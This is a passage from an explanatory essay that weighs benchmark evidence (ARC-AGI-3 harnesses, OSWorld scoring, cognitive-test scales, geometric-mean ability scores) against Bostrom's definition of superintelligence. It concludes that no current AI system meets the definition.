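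Both scores came from the same model but different *harnesses*, the software that controls what information a model receives and what it can keep in memory. ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, gave the lower score. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing long records of earlier moves. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, which seems right for ranking them. But Bostrom's definition is about an intellect and doesn't exclude one that uses external memory. If people can use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, the higher score is a reasonable measure of the whole system.

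The best AI system was well behind ordinary people at these games with one harness and matched them with the other. Neither score could show that it was superintelligent in this field, because people already get full marks. To show that a machine learns unfamiliar games much better than people do, somebody would have to build games that people find hard.

An AI agent's test results can depend as much on the scoring method as on the software. OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI agents can operate a computer, can give marks only for completed tasks or also for parts of them. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent has a 93% chance of getting each one right, regardless of how it does on the others. It would average 93% with partial marks but complete the whole task only 48% of the time. The 48% figure is more useful to a manager who wants to hand over a job without checking it, while the 93%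 figure is more useful to one who plans to correct the agent's work. The gap widens with longer tasks. With 50 steps, the same agent would still average 93% but complete fewer than 3% of its tasks.

A more basic problem is that many AI tests have no good human score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework co-written by a Google researcher, finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Judging AI systems against the definition requires such comparisons, because it refers to the best human brains.

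### Uneven ability

Present AI systems have uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues write that these systems are already superhuman in many respects, but are not yet general enough to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, the requirement for level 2 on the earlier scale. A model can therefore produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and still lack the breadth of ordinary human ability.

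Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" allows some exceptions, but it works best if they are isolated, like a weakness in music alone. Present systems tend to be weak in abilities that many fields require. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) grades AI with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100% matches a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer systems have better ways of keeping notes, as the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests, but memory still illustrates how a single weakness can account for all the exceptions the definition allows. A system without long-term memory could still prove a theorem in an afternoon, but it would struggle to treat a patient over several years, run a laboratory or bring up a child.

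Performance can also be uneven within a field, so the result depends on how many of the field's tasks a machine must win. Suppose each of ten fields contains ten tasks, and a machine far outdoes the best specialists at eight tasks in every field. It passes in all ten fields if winning most of the tasks is enough, but in none if it has to win nine. Medicine is a realistic case, because a system might diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor and still be unreliable at noticing that a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom.

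*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) accounts for uneven abilities by using a different kind of average. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, such as planning, memory and cooperation, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. With equal weights, mind C in the ten-field example, with its 200s and 60s, drops from an average of 130 to about 110. Because no ability can score above 1, a system also can't make up for a weakness with exceptional strength elsewhere.

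A geometric mean can be too severe, however, because a single zero brings the whole score to zero. One of the ten abilities on Chojecki's list is controlling a body, so an uploaded mind without robot limbs could outthink everyone and still score zero. Bostrom's definition is less strict about such gaps, but it has no rule for deciding when a mind's abilities are too uneven to qualify.

On the evidence available in October 2026, no AI system meets Bostrom's definition. The best systems may match or exceed the top human specialists in parts of mathematics and in short-term persuasion. Published results suggest that they fall short of the top specialists in experimental research, and no existing measure could show that a system meets the definition in general wisdom.

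### Two ways to read the gaps

Some people take these results as evidence that the gaps are closing one after another. Scores on Tier 4 went from 5% to saturation in fourteen months. AI systems needed more than five years to reach scores in the high nineties on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, which appeared in 2019. On ARC-AGI-3, they got most of the way there in six months, even by the lower of Astra's two scores.

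If this reading is right, superintelligence could arrive very soon after human-level AI. A jagged system reaches human level overall only when its weakest fields do, and by then its strongest fields will be far above that level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Some of the work that Bostrom expected to come after human-level AI would already be done.

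The other reading is that abilities don't rise together, so progress in one field is a poor guide to progress in another. The ARC tests also provide evidence for this reading. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best systems had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 but initially scored only 0.5% on the new test, so little of what they had learned for the old puzzles carried over. In the fields where AI is improving fast, a computer can mark the results by checking a proof, scoring a game or adding up donations. Developers can use those marks as rewards to train a system, but can do so only clumsily where marking takes a committee of experts or a thirty-year wait.

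The two readings agree about mathematics and games but differ about work that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing a good research question or giving wise advice. There is little evidence about how well AI systems do such work. Morris and colleagues thought the order in which systems gain skills could also matter for safety, since a system that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. We should expect roughly that order if skills that can be checked automatically keep improving faster than others.

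The record so far supports the first reading for any ability that people can test and score, and the number of such abilities keeps growing. It supports that reading much less for the rest of Bostrom's list. Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with the latest models and a few dozen papers would distinguish between the readings better than another mathematics test, because the judges would be marking work that no program can yet mark.
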